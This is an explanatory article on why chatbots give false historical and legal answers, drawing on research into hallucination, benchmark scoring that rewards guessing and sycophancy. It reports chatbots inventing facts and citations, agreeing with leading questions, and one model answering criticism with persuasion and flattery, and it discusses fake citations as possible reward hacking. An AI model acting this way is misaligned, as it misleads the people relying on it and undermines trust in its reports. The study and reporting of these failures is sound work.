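# False historical and legal claims from chatbots used for research by non-experts

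## What a chatbot does when asked a research question

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary prose. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. People ask them about almost anything, including history and law, and often get useful answers. Some of the answers are false, though, and a false answer is usually worded as confidently as a true one. The harm is greatest when someone with no training in the subject uses a false answer in, for example, a video or a court filing.

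Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the wording of the question in between. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42% of adults, ahead of work, entertainment and medical advice. Among all adults, 44% use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini. People also see AI-written answers without opening a chatbot, because search engines now put them above the list of links. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes.

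Survey data from outside the United States is more limited but shows a similar trend. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people in six countries who use AI systems to look for information every week more than doubled in a year, to 24%. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users by OpenAI's own count, which Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, gave in an interview reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). Fry also said that ChatGPT's search volume is about 20% of Google's, but this figure is less reliable. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, and an outside estimate from mid-2025 data was about 12%.

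Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* summarises research by OpenAI and Harvard on about 1.1 million conversations, in which 24% of messages were requests for information, up from 14% a year earlier. ChatGPT then had 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day. This suggests roughly 600 million requests for information daily.

### From question to answer

When a user asks a chatbot "Which US presidents pardoned relatives?", software first splits the question into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Presidents" may be a single token, while "pardoned" may be split in two. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, typically of 100,000 entries or more, and the model works only with these numbers. The input also includes the company's standing instructions and anything the user typed earlier in the conversation, both of which come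 before the question.

From this sequence the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary: how likely it is to come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set for the following token. The answer grows in this way until the software draws a token that marks the end. If *q* is the whole input and the answer consists of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the chance of getting exactly that answer is a product:

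P(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | *q*) = P(*t*₁ | *q*) × P(*t*₂ | *q*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁)

One answer drawn like this is a sample. Another run of the same question gives another sample, which may differ.

Suppose a chatbot's answer so far reads "Bill Clinton pardoned his half-brother Roger. Another president who pardoned a relative was", all of it accurate, and the model gives the next word a 70% probability of being "Joe", 25% "Donald" and 5% "Woodrow" (the numbers are invented). "Joe" leads to Joe Biden, who pardoned his son Hunter in 2024. "Donald" leads to Donald Trump, who pardoned Charles Kushner, his daughter's father-in-law, in 2020. "Woodrow" leads to the false claim that Woodrow Wilson pardoned a brother-in-law, which a television commentator shared publicly in December 2024. If a thousand people reach this point in the answer, about fifty of them will read about Wilson,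 without seeing that "Woodrow" had only a 5% probability. The sentence will still read smoothly, because every later probability takes "Woodrow" as given, and the most likely continuations are the ones that fit it, such as a surname, a family relation and the relative's name.

Developers can make the draw more or less random with a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the three probabilities above become roughly 88%, 11% and 0.5%, and close to zero the software picks "Joe" practically every time. A low temperature therefore makes answers more consistent, whether the model gives the highest probability to "Joe" or to "Woodrow".

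Current chatbots often write working text before the visible reply, in which they may try out a name and then reject it. This catches many mistakes. However, chatbots produce the working text by the same kind of random sampling as the reply, so it can also vary from one run to the next.

Chance is one reason two people can type identical words and get different lists. Their earlier conversations may also differ, or the company may have replaced the model between their questions. The question itself may also be ambiguous. For example, a daughter's father-in-law may or may not count as a relative, so a list with Kushner on it and a list without him are both defensible. That difference reflects the ambiguity of "relative" and doesn't show whether the chatbot is reliable.

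### With web pages or without

Up to this point the model has used only the input and its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. This is commonly called answering from memory, but the term is loose. The model has tendencies to continue a text in one way rather than another, not a file of pardons to look up. Those tendencies are strong where the training text covered a subject often and consistently.

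When a chatbot uses web search, the model writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds extracts from those pages to the sequence of tokens before the answer begins. (Much of ChatGPT's searching probably runs through Microsoft's Bing, alongside OpenAI's own index, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on The Verge.) The model then draws tokens as before, but their probabilities now also depend on the extracts. If one extract contains a good list of family pardons, the probability of "Woodrow" may fall from 5% to almost nothing.

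Users often let the chatbot decide whether to search the web, and its choice depends on the question. Schwartz quotes Fry as saying that ChatGPT searches when people look up a person, place or thing and need current information, and also for questions on finance and health. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI's count of searches excludes requests to define a term and simple how-to questions. The pardon question could go either way because it is about people, but most of them are long dead. A person who asks what a legal term means may well get an answer that doesn't draw on any web page.

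In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on how communication researchers should think about AI errors, Shao (2025) accepts that search can improve a chatbot's accuracy but argues that false statements persist because the model still produces text by predicting the next word. The pages it fetches may also contradict one another, or somebody may have planted them. Shao opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, repeated as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers.

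An answer from memory and an answer from fetched pages can look much the same to a reader, because the same model writes both in the same style. Links are the visible difference. They are useful, but a link after a paragraph shows only that a page exists and that the software associated it with the passage. Three sentences may come from the page and a fourth from memory, with nothing to show which is which. Someone who copies a couple of sentences into a script or a draft chapter also usually leaves out the links.

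It is hard to establish how many people follow the links. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covers news rather than research, found that 4% of all respondents in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so the share among users would be around four in nine, or less than half. These figures are self-reported and may overstate how often people click through.

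### Four kinds of error

False or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact are usually called hallucinations. Shao distinguishes them from ordinary misinformation because they don't come from a person who intends to deceive or who mistakenly believes the claim. The way companies train and score models helps explain why they produce such statements when they could decline to answer. For someone checking an answer, knowing what kind of error to look for matters more, because the four kinds below require different checks. All the examples are made up.

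The simplest false claim is an invented fact. For example, a chatbot might reply that Millard Fillmore pardoned a cousin for mail theft in 1852. The claim is plausible because Fillmore was president that year and people did steal mail, but the chatbot invented both the cousin and the pardon.

When the user asks for a source, the chatbot cites page 212 of R. Halloway's *Clemency and Kin in the Early Republic* (1987), but no author of that name wrote such a book. This is an invented citation, a reference to a case, book, article, record or quotation that does not exist. It can do more damage than a claim with no source, because a page number suggests that somebody has already checked. It is also the easiest of the four to expose, at least for anyone who searches a library catalogue.

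A misdescribed source is harder to catch. Here the chatbot states that Alexander Hamilton argued in Federalist No. 74 against letting presidents pardon their own families. Hamilton did write that essay, it is about the pardon power, and it is easy to find. But he argues in it that one person should hold the power, and he does not mention relatives. A reader who confirms only that the essay exists will wrongly trust the chatbot's description of it.

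Finally, an answer can be true and still mislead because it omits a decisive condition. Suppose a user asks, "Can the president pardon my brother?" and the chatbot replies, "Yes, a president may pardon anyone, family or stranger." The president may indeed pardon a relative, but only for offences against the United States. If a state court convicted the brother, the president cannot pardon him. Each word of the reply can be defended, so it is not strictly a hallucination, but it belongs with the other errors because a person who acts on it ends up just as badly off.

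One answer can contain several of these errors, and a low rate of one kind is weak evidence about the rates of the others. Shao cites a test in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented, a far lower rate than earlier studies found. But the test covered scientific topics with a broad, settled consensus, and it did not count real references that the model described wrongly. Web search probably shifts the balance further from invented sources towards misdescribed ones, because a chatbot that links to pages it has fetched has less occasion to invent a book but can still misreport a page or omit a crucial clause.

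### People who publish or act on the answers

Non-expert creators make something that other people will rely on, in a field in which they have no training. A chatbot's wrong answer can reach others through their work, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about presidential pardons want to settle an argument, and a wrong answer goes no further than the people arguing. Non-expert creators include makers of history videos, podcasters, political commentators, bloggers and popular book writers. They also include people who argue their own cases in court, whom courts call self-represented litigants ("pro se" in American usage), and whose writing goes to a judge and an opponent. The label depends on the subject, not on intelligence or schooling, so it also covers a surgeon with a podcast on the Roman army.

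According to NewscastStudio's summary, *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 27% of respondents worldwide in the institute's 2026 survey get some news from individual creators who focus on news, and 46% get some from creators of any type.

These people lack the background knowledge that makes a wrong answer look wrong. A historian who has spent years on Wilson's papers knows the family and stops at the name of an unfamiliar brother-in-law. A lawyer who reads that a client has two years to sue over an injury will ask who the defendant is, because claims against a city often require written notice within months. Neither has to be suspicious of chatbots to do this, because the answer conflicts with something they already know. A person without that knowledge can judge only how the answer is written, and it is written well. Shao cites studies in which users based their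 trust in AI on fluency, tone and apparent authority, but calls the special persuasiveness of hallucinations speculative until it is properly tested.

Shao notes that vague or under-specified requests make hallucinations more likely. People new to a subject tend to ask vague questions because they do not yet know which details matter. The injured person asks how long there is to sue but doesn't mention the state, the date of the fall, or that the claim is against a city, all of which a lawyer would have included.

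*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. The survey can count only inaccuracies that people recognised, or thought they recognised, and newcomers to a subject are less able to spot them. In the Reuters Institute survey, a third of those who use chatbots for news ask the chatbots themselves to assess whether a source is reliable.

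## Why a model gives a false answer with confidence

In May 2025, researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes false answers to the two stages in which companies build a model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly. The paper argues that pretraining would produce some false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true, and that the tests companies use to compare finished models then reward guessing over answering "I don't know".

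### Facts without a pattern

Spelling follows rules, so a model trained on enough text can spell words that rarely appeared in it. But no rule connects a person's name or job to their birthday, so if the training text never gave the date, every day of the year is about equally plausible. Many facts in history and law are similarly arbitrary, such as the maiden name of a senator's wife or the number of days a particular town allows for a claim.

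Nobody can count the facts that a text leaves out, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them. In a collection of statements about people's birthdays, the share about people who are mentioned only once approximates the chance that the next statement would be about someone not yet mentioned. If 20 statements in 100 are about people mentioned only once, roughly one new statement in five will be about someone new. A model may well memorise a date from a single obituary, but the share of such single mentions indicates how much the model never saw.

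Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, *sr*. For facts with no pattern, they prove that a pretrained model's error rate, *err*, has a floor, which holds with at least 99% probability:

*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training statements and *E* is the number of wrong answers each question has (the smallest number, if questions differ). The last term, *δ*, measures how badly the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and *δ* is based on a looser version of this check.

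Suppose the training text has 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of them about people who appear only once. Then *sr* is 0.20. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/*E* is about 0.005, and the term with *N* is about 0.015. The floor is therefore 0.18 − *δ*. If the model is well calibrated and the questions come in the same mix as in the training text, at least 18% of its replies to birthday questions will be false. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the floor drops to about 8%, and with ten thousand it falls below zero and gives no useful minimum. There is also no useful minimum for country capitals, which models rarely get wrong, because capitals come up so often that their singleton rate is close to zero.

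Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out questions and "I don't know" replies. The newer proof covers both, and it belongs to a more general argument about telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test that mixes true statements and random plausible errors in equal numbers. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and as false otherwise. If *m* is the share of statements that this judge gets wrong, and *V* is the number of acceptable replies to a question, then

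*err* ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

For a birthday, *V* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and *E* is 364, so a model that misjudges 15% of the statements will produce false ones at least 29.5% of the time, again minus *δ*. Writing a true sentence is in this sense harder than recognising one, because the writer has to avoid every false alternative.

A model can avoid false statements if its calibration error, *δ*, is large. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a lookup table and replies "I don't know" to everything else never states a falsehood, but it predicts ordinary text very badly. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because a miscalibrated model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have just been pretrained. Post-training could in principle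 teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure, so they need a separate explanation for why chatbots still guess.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Companies compare their models on standard sets of questions, or benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right about a date scores 0.1 points on average by stating it and zero by declining, and guessing still has the higher average score when the chance is 1%. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

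*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, compares two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave more than three times as many false answers.

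The proposed remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the price in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*), then a model with probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version gives 2, a slip that the later one corrects.) A model that is 60% sure who signed a treaty would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from naming somebody, and should decline. At 80% it would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and should answer.

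Models change how often they decline to answer when told how answers will be scored. When the instructions made clear that only correct answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini declined 1.5% of the questions instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose slightly above o4-mini's. But models still answer too often when wrong answers are penalized. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with penalties of 3 and 9 points. All four finished below zero, so each would have scored better by declining every question.

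Accuracy scores can also discourage a company from fixing the problem. One simple fix is to have the model answer twice and decline if the two answers conflict. On Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%, so the model would look worse on most leaderboards.

Human raters influence the tone of a model's answers as well as their content. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the raters whose judgments are used in post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on those judgments will tend to sound sure whether or not it is right.

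### Objections

The theorem and the arithmetic of guessing are hard to dispute, but it is less certain that benchmarks are the reason finished chatbots still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual scoring rewards guessing, and that models decline more often when a question states a penalty for wrong answers. They do not test whether a model trained under different scoring hallucinates less. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which might well prefer an explanation that spreads responsibility across the field. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which declined most SimpleQA questions, while the old benchmarks were still in use, so those benchmarks don't prevent a developer from releasing a model that often declines to answer.

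*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining. It only computes the next token, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the fact that it must generate something. This is a fair warning against picturing the model as a student deciding whether to bluff. The objection is weaker against the argument about incentives, because "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training and instructions can change its probability, as GPT-5-mini's drop from 63.2% to 1.5% shows. The remaining concern is that a model might learn to produce "I don't know" in the wrong places.

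Other researchers think Kalai and colleagues are too optimistic. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses their account alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination. That would seem to include declining to answer a question that has a true answer, so their standard is stricter than requiring a chatbot to avoid stating falsehoods.

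Missing facts explain only some false answers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, with web search off, eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models picked the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many of these cases, the model gave the deciding fact correctly when asked about it separately. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to strong associations from the training text. In their everyday example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because short distances are usually associated with it, although the car has to get there too. Kalai and colleagues include such errors under "poor models", but their bound doesn't measure them.

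The bound also explains invented citations poorly, as Kalai and colleagues admit. A published book or article usually turns up in several places, such as library catalogues and other people's footnotes, so references should have a low singleton rate. Yet they are a well-known source of hallucinations. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether training leads models to invent citations. He put 900 questions on US federal case law, computing-related science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some straight from pretraining and others from later stages. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate further in post-trained models, and the change was 47.8 percentage points greater than in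 pretrained ones. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so part of the increase was specific to citations.

Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply citations when asked, and that alone might explain the pattern. He had also predicted that post-training would increase invention most where the temptation to invent was greatest, but it didn't. The models were far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so the percentages don't apply to ChatGPT or Gemini. If the effect runs in the same direction in those chatbots, that is a problem for non-experts, because asking for sources is the obvious precaution for them to take.

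### Familiar names

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, so something inside the model must determine whether it answers or declines. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, and measured how each one strengthened or weakened others.

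Researchers found that when a user asked a model a question, features that lead to a reply such as "I can't answer that" became active by default. Other features responded to names that appeared often in the model's training data, and these suppressed the refusal. A question about which sport Michael Jordan plays activated the familiar-name features, and the model replied "basketball". For Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, those features stayed inactive and the model said that it couldn't find him. When the researchers artificially activated those features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

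The same error can occur without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal to answer, but the model had no reliable link from the name to a title, so it gave a plausible one.

This evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one model that is now old, and current chatbots may work differently. If the mechanism is general, though, a historical researcher's question about Woodrow Wilson's obscure brother-in-law would be riskier than one about a person nobody has heard of, because Wilson's familiar name would make the model less likely to decline to answer even though it lacks the fact. The same could apply to a question about a minor clause of a famous statute.

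### Leading questions

A user can also introduce a false claim in the question. "Why did Woodrow Wilson pardon his brother-in-law?" assumes a pardon that never happened, while "Which relatives, if any, did Woodrow Wilson pardon?" does not. In ordinary writing, a question that begins "Why did" is usually followed by a reason, and less often by a reply that rejects the premise. Unless post-training has made such a rejection likely enough, the model will give a reason for the pardon.

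A user who asks "Wilson pardoned his brother-in-law, didn't he?" leaves room for a no, but post-training may make the model more likely to say yes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points to evidence that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, and training on their ratings passes that preference on to the model. *New sources of inaccuracy?* also warns of answers that confirm what users expect.

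People who are new to a subject probably ask leading questions more often, because they start from something they half remember or hope is true. A tenant who asks "Which law lets me stop paying rent until the heating works?" assumes that such a law exists. Some places do have one, usually with conditions, so the model has plenty of real text from which to build a false answer for a tenant who lives somewhere without one.

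Arguing with the chatbot afterwards may not help, because neither of the two reactions described in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* gives the user new evidence. In a Harvard study, consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output, and the more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasion, including flattery. In the more familiar reaction, the chatbot agrees that it was wrong and then makes another error.

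### When the chatbot searches the web

Web search can supply facts missing from the training text, and Kalai and colleagues accept that it reduces hallucinations. However, they point out that when a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still favours guessing. A search that does find something can fail in other ways. The examples that follow are made up, except where a source is named.

Sometimes the search finds the wrong page. A user asks about pardons by President Johnson, meaning Andrew, and the search engine returns an article on Lyndon Johnson. Or someone hurt on a city pavement gets a general page on injury claims that doesn't cover claims against cities. The chatbot may summarise either page accurately and still mislead the user.

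A chatbot may also misread the right page. Court judgments often set out the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it, and a chatbot that works from an extract can report that argument as the law. Similarly, if a history article says that a senator's enemies accused him of selling pardons, the chatbot might state as fact that he sold them.

A chatbot may repeat a satirical page accurately and still give a false answer, as Google's AI Overview did with the April Fool's story about bees. A human reader might notice the date, the name of the site or the silly picture. An extract may include none of these, which makes a joke written as a news report hard to tell from a real one.

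The most deceptive error for a careful reader is probably a correct link beside a sentence that the linked page doesn't support. Suppose a chatbot writes that George Washington pardoned two men convicted of treason after the Whiskey Rebellion, one of them his cousin, and links to a page on the rebellion. The page confirms the two pardons but doesn't mention a cousin, a detail the model added. Somebody who skims the page will find the pardons and may trust the rest.

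In 2024, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran an early test of ChatGPT's search feature and found that its links were unreliable. According to The Decoder's *Media personalities stumble as ChatGPT invents presidential pardon history*, 153 of the 200 news citations checked (about 77%) had wrong or partly wrong attributions. Some answers linked to plagiarised copies of an article instead of the original. ChatGPT often misquoted or misrepresented even publishers that had partnered with OpenAI. The test is now two years old, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots. It also measured whether ChatGPT credited the right source, not whether its statements were true.

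Naboulsi notes that even commercial legal research products that search a database of cases before replying still give false answers.

### How often current models are wrong, and how often they decline

The SimpleQA results describe in some detail the models people were using in early 2026. The figures below for the four larger models are calculated from the scores Kalai and colleagues report, so they may be off by about a point. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly.

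| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% | 97% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the six models, but when it didn't have the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions, and it got about as many wrong as Gemini but far fewer right.

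Newer models do better, and some decline to answer much more readily. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, covers law and the humanities along with business, health, science and software. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. When it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer somewhat more than half the time.

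Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores only 4% on that last measure, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. If a model with that rate got 60 questions in 100 right (an invented number), it would get one or two wrong and decline or partly answer the other 38 or so. The questions differ from SimpleQA's, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as the one between 4% and Gemini 3 Pro's 97%.

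A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, however. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next after Google's models at 8%, presumably because it declines most of what it can't answer. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. These percentages also don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so its test is harder than most of what people ask, and a recall test doesn't measure errors caused by leading questions or misread web pages.

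Fewer errors may not mean proportionally less harm. Axios raises the possibility that people will stop checking answers once chatbots are right often enough. If a chatbot's error rate fell from 10% to 5% while the share of unchecked answers rose from 50% to 100%, just as many false answers would go unchecked.

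## False historical claims and quotations that were published

Most unchecked answers go unreported because the people who received them have no reason to mention them. A few are known in detail because someone published the answer and someone else checked it. These cases can't show how common such errors are, and they probably over-represent well-known people, whose mistakes attract attention.

### The pardons of December 2024

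In early December 2024, President Joe Biden pardoned his son Hunter, who faced possible prison time for federal gun and tax offences. Biden had promised not to, and critics accused him of setting a precedent. On 2 December, Ana Navarro-Cárdenas, a commentator on CNN and the talk show *The View*, posted on X that Woodrow Wilson had pardoned "his brother-in-law, Hunter deButts", Bill Clinton his brother Roger, and Donald Trump his daughter's father-in-law, Charles Kushner. She had got these supposed examples of presidents pardoning relatives from ChatGPT. The post had more than 3 million views, according to KSDK's *No, Jimmy Carter and George H.W. Bush did not pardon family members*, an article by the fact-checking team VERIFY.

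The Clinton and Trump pardons are real, but there is no sign that Woodrow Wilson had a brother-in-law named Hunter deButts. Check Your Fact's *Did Woodrow Wilson Pardon A Brother-In-Law Named Hunter deButts?* checked the families of both of Wilson's wives. Ellen Wilson had two brothers, both called Axson, and Edith Wilson was one of eleven children, none of them named Hunter deButts. This doesn't rule out a sister's husband. Elizabeth Lopatto, who checked the claim for the technology site The Verge, is quoted by The Decoder as writing that she couldn't prove Wilson never pardoned a man of that name, only that any such man wasn't his brother-in-law.

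Other X users challenged the claim first, and Isaac Schorr then reported on it for the news site Mediaite, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *CNN, The View Commentator Ana Navarro-Cárdenas Cites Apparent ChatGPT Hallucination*. On 3 December Navarro-Cárdenas posted a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, thanked the "Twitter sleuths" and told them to "take it up with Chat GPT". Without the screenshot, the source of the name would have been uncertain.

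KSDK reports that Lopatto then asked ChatGPT about deButts, and it replied that he had married Wilson's sister Annie. Annie's husband was in fact George Howe. When VERIFY asked whether Wilson had a brother-in-law named deButts, ChatGPT said deButts was a son-in-law, married to Wilson's daughter Margaret, who in fact never married. It also named the wrong mother for Margaret before correcting itself.

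Both follow-up questions supplied the name, so ChatGPT's acceptance of it is no evidence that the man existed. ChatGPT gave deButts a different wife each time, which shows that its answers were unreliable, but a person who asked only once would not have seen that.

False claims also circulated that week that George H. W. Bush had pardoned his son Neil and that Jimmy Carter had pardoned his brother Billy. Lopatto got both claims from ChatGPT. When VERIFY asked about each pardon directly, ChatGPT was wrong about Neil Bush and right about Billy Carter. The Decoder reports that Lopatto also got some wrong answers about pardons from Google's Gemini and from Perplexity, an AI search service.

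The US Department of Justice publishes a list of every presidential pardon since Richard Nixon's time, and neither Billy Carter nor Neil Bush is on it. Neither man had an obvious crime to be pardoned for. The Senate investigated Carter over a $220,000 loan from Libyan officials, but its report did not recommend criminal charges. The federal government sued Bush and other officials of Silverado, a failed savings and loan company, and he paid $50,000 of a $49.5 million settlement. A pardon lifts punishment for federal crimes, so it could not have ended the lawsuit against Bush.

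KSDK goes too far in concluding that neither man could be pardoned because neither faced criminal charges. Gerald Ford pardoned Nixon in 1974 for any federal crimes Nixon might have committed as president, although no prosecutor had charged him. Bush could have done the same for his son, but the Department of Justice list shows that he didn't.

The false claim that Neil Bush was pardoned also appeared in *Esquire*. On 3 December the magazine published a column by Charles P. Pierce based entirely on it, and later replaced the whole column with an editor's note. A spokesperson for Hearst, which publishes *Esquire*, told Lopatto that Pierce had not used ChatGPT, but declined to explain how the error happened. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, found it "unlikely that generative AI wasn't involved somewhere". But people were repeating the claim on social media that week,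 so Pierce may have picked it up there.

### Lopatto and Gruber on chatbots as search engines

Lopatto's article was headlined "Stop Using Generative AI as a Search Engine". Her main complaint was that a chatbot gave her an answer of uncertain origin, so she still had to find the primary source, which Google's older search results had linked to directly. She accepted that journalists should check what ChatGPT tells them, but she worried more about other people who trust its answers in private, which she thought happened far more often than the public embarrassments.

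Gruber praised the article but rejected its headline. In *Don't Throw the Baby Out With the Generative AI Bullshit Bathwater*, he says he treats ChatGPT like a college intern, expecting accurate work but double-checking all of it. He compares the argument against chatbots to the 1990s argument against citing web pages, which was that anyone could publish a page and change it at any time. People learned to use the web even though that objection was correct.

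On 6 December he also tested ChatGPT by asking it for controversial pardons of "family members, friends, administration officials, and cronies", with an emphasis on the last hundred years. The transcript, Gruber (2024), lists Hunter Biden, Roger Clinton and Charles Kushner among others. For Bush it names former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, and for Carter the men who had evaded the Vietnam draft. Neil Bush and Billy Carter don't appear. Gruber was "quite certain" that the answer was completely true, and called a longer follow-up list of Trump's pardons "all factual".

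The follow-up list wrongly describes the financier Michael Milken as having been convicted of insider trading in the 1980s. He pleaded guilty in 1990, to other securities offences. Still, this is a far better result than Lopatto's, and web search probably explains much of the difference. The first answer included a pardon only days old, which the model could not have learned in training. Gruber's request was also open-ended and didn't suggest any name. The test doesn't show what ChatGPT would have said about Wilson, because its answers covered only the past century and Wilson left office in 1921.

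Gruber and Lopatto agree that somebody has to check the answer but disagree about who will. Because he already knew the subject, Gruber noticed that the first list left out Steve Bannon and put Carter and Ford in the wrong order. Someone who had never heard of Bannon would have thought the list was complete. Lopatto's advice is safer for that reader and for anyone who won't open the links.

### A book about truth

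Steven Rosenbaum, a filmmaker and media entrepreneur, spent about four years on *The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI affects what people believe. In *I wrote The Future of Truth* (Rosenbaum, 2026), he says he wrote it himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He used ChatGPT and Claude, and disclosed his use of AI in the book's acknowledgments.

An imprint of BenBella Books published Rosenbaum's book on truth in the age of AI in May 2026, with a foreword by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and more than 400 citations. Five days later Ben Mullin, a media reporter at *The New York Times*, asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The *Times* then contacted several people the book quoted by name. Its report, which the *Miami Herald* also ran under the headline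 *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, describes several kinds of error.

The technology journalist Kara Swisher was quoted as writing that an AI language model "is like a mirror". She told the newspaper that she never said it and that it made her sound pompous. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found two quotations attributed to her book *How Emotions Are Made* that aren't in it. She also objected to the published claim that "emotional and social signals" come together when young people say that something feels true, because she thinks a signal is emotional or social only once the brain gives it that meaning.

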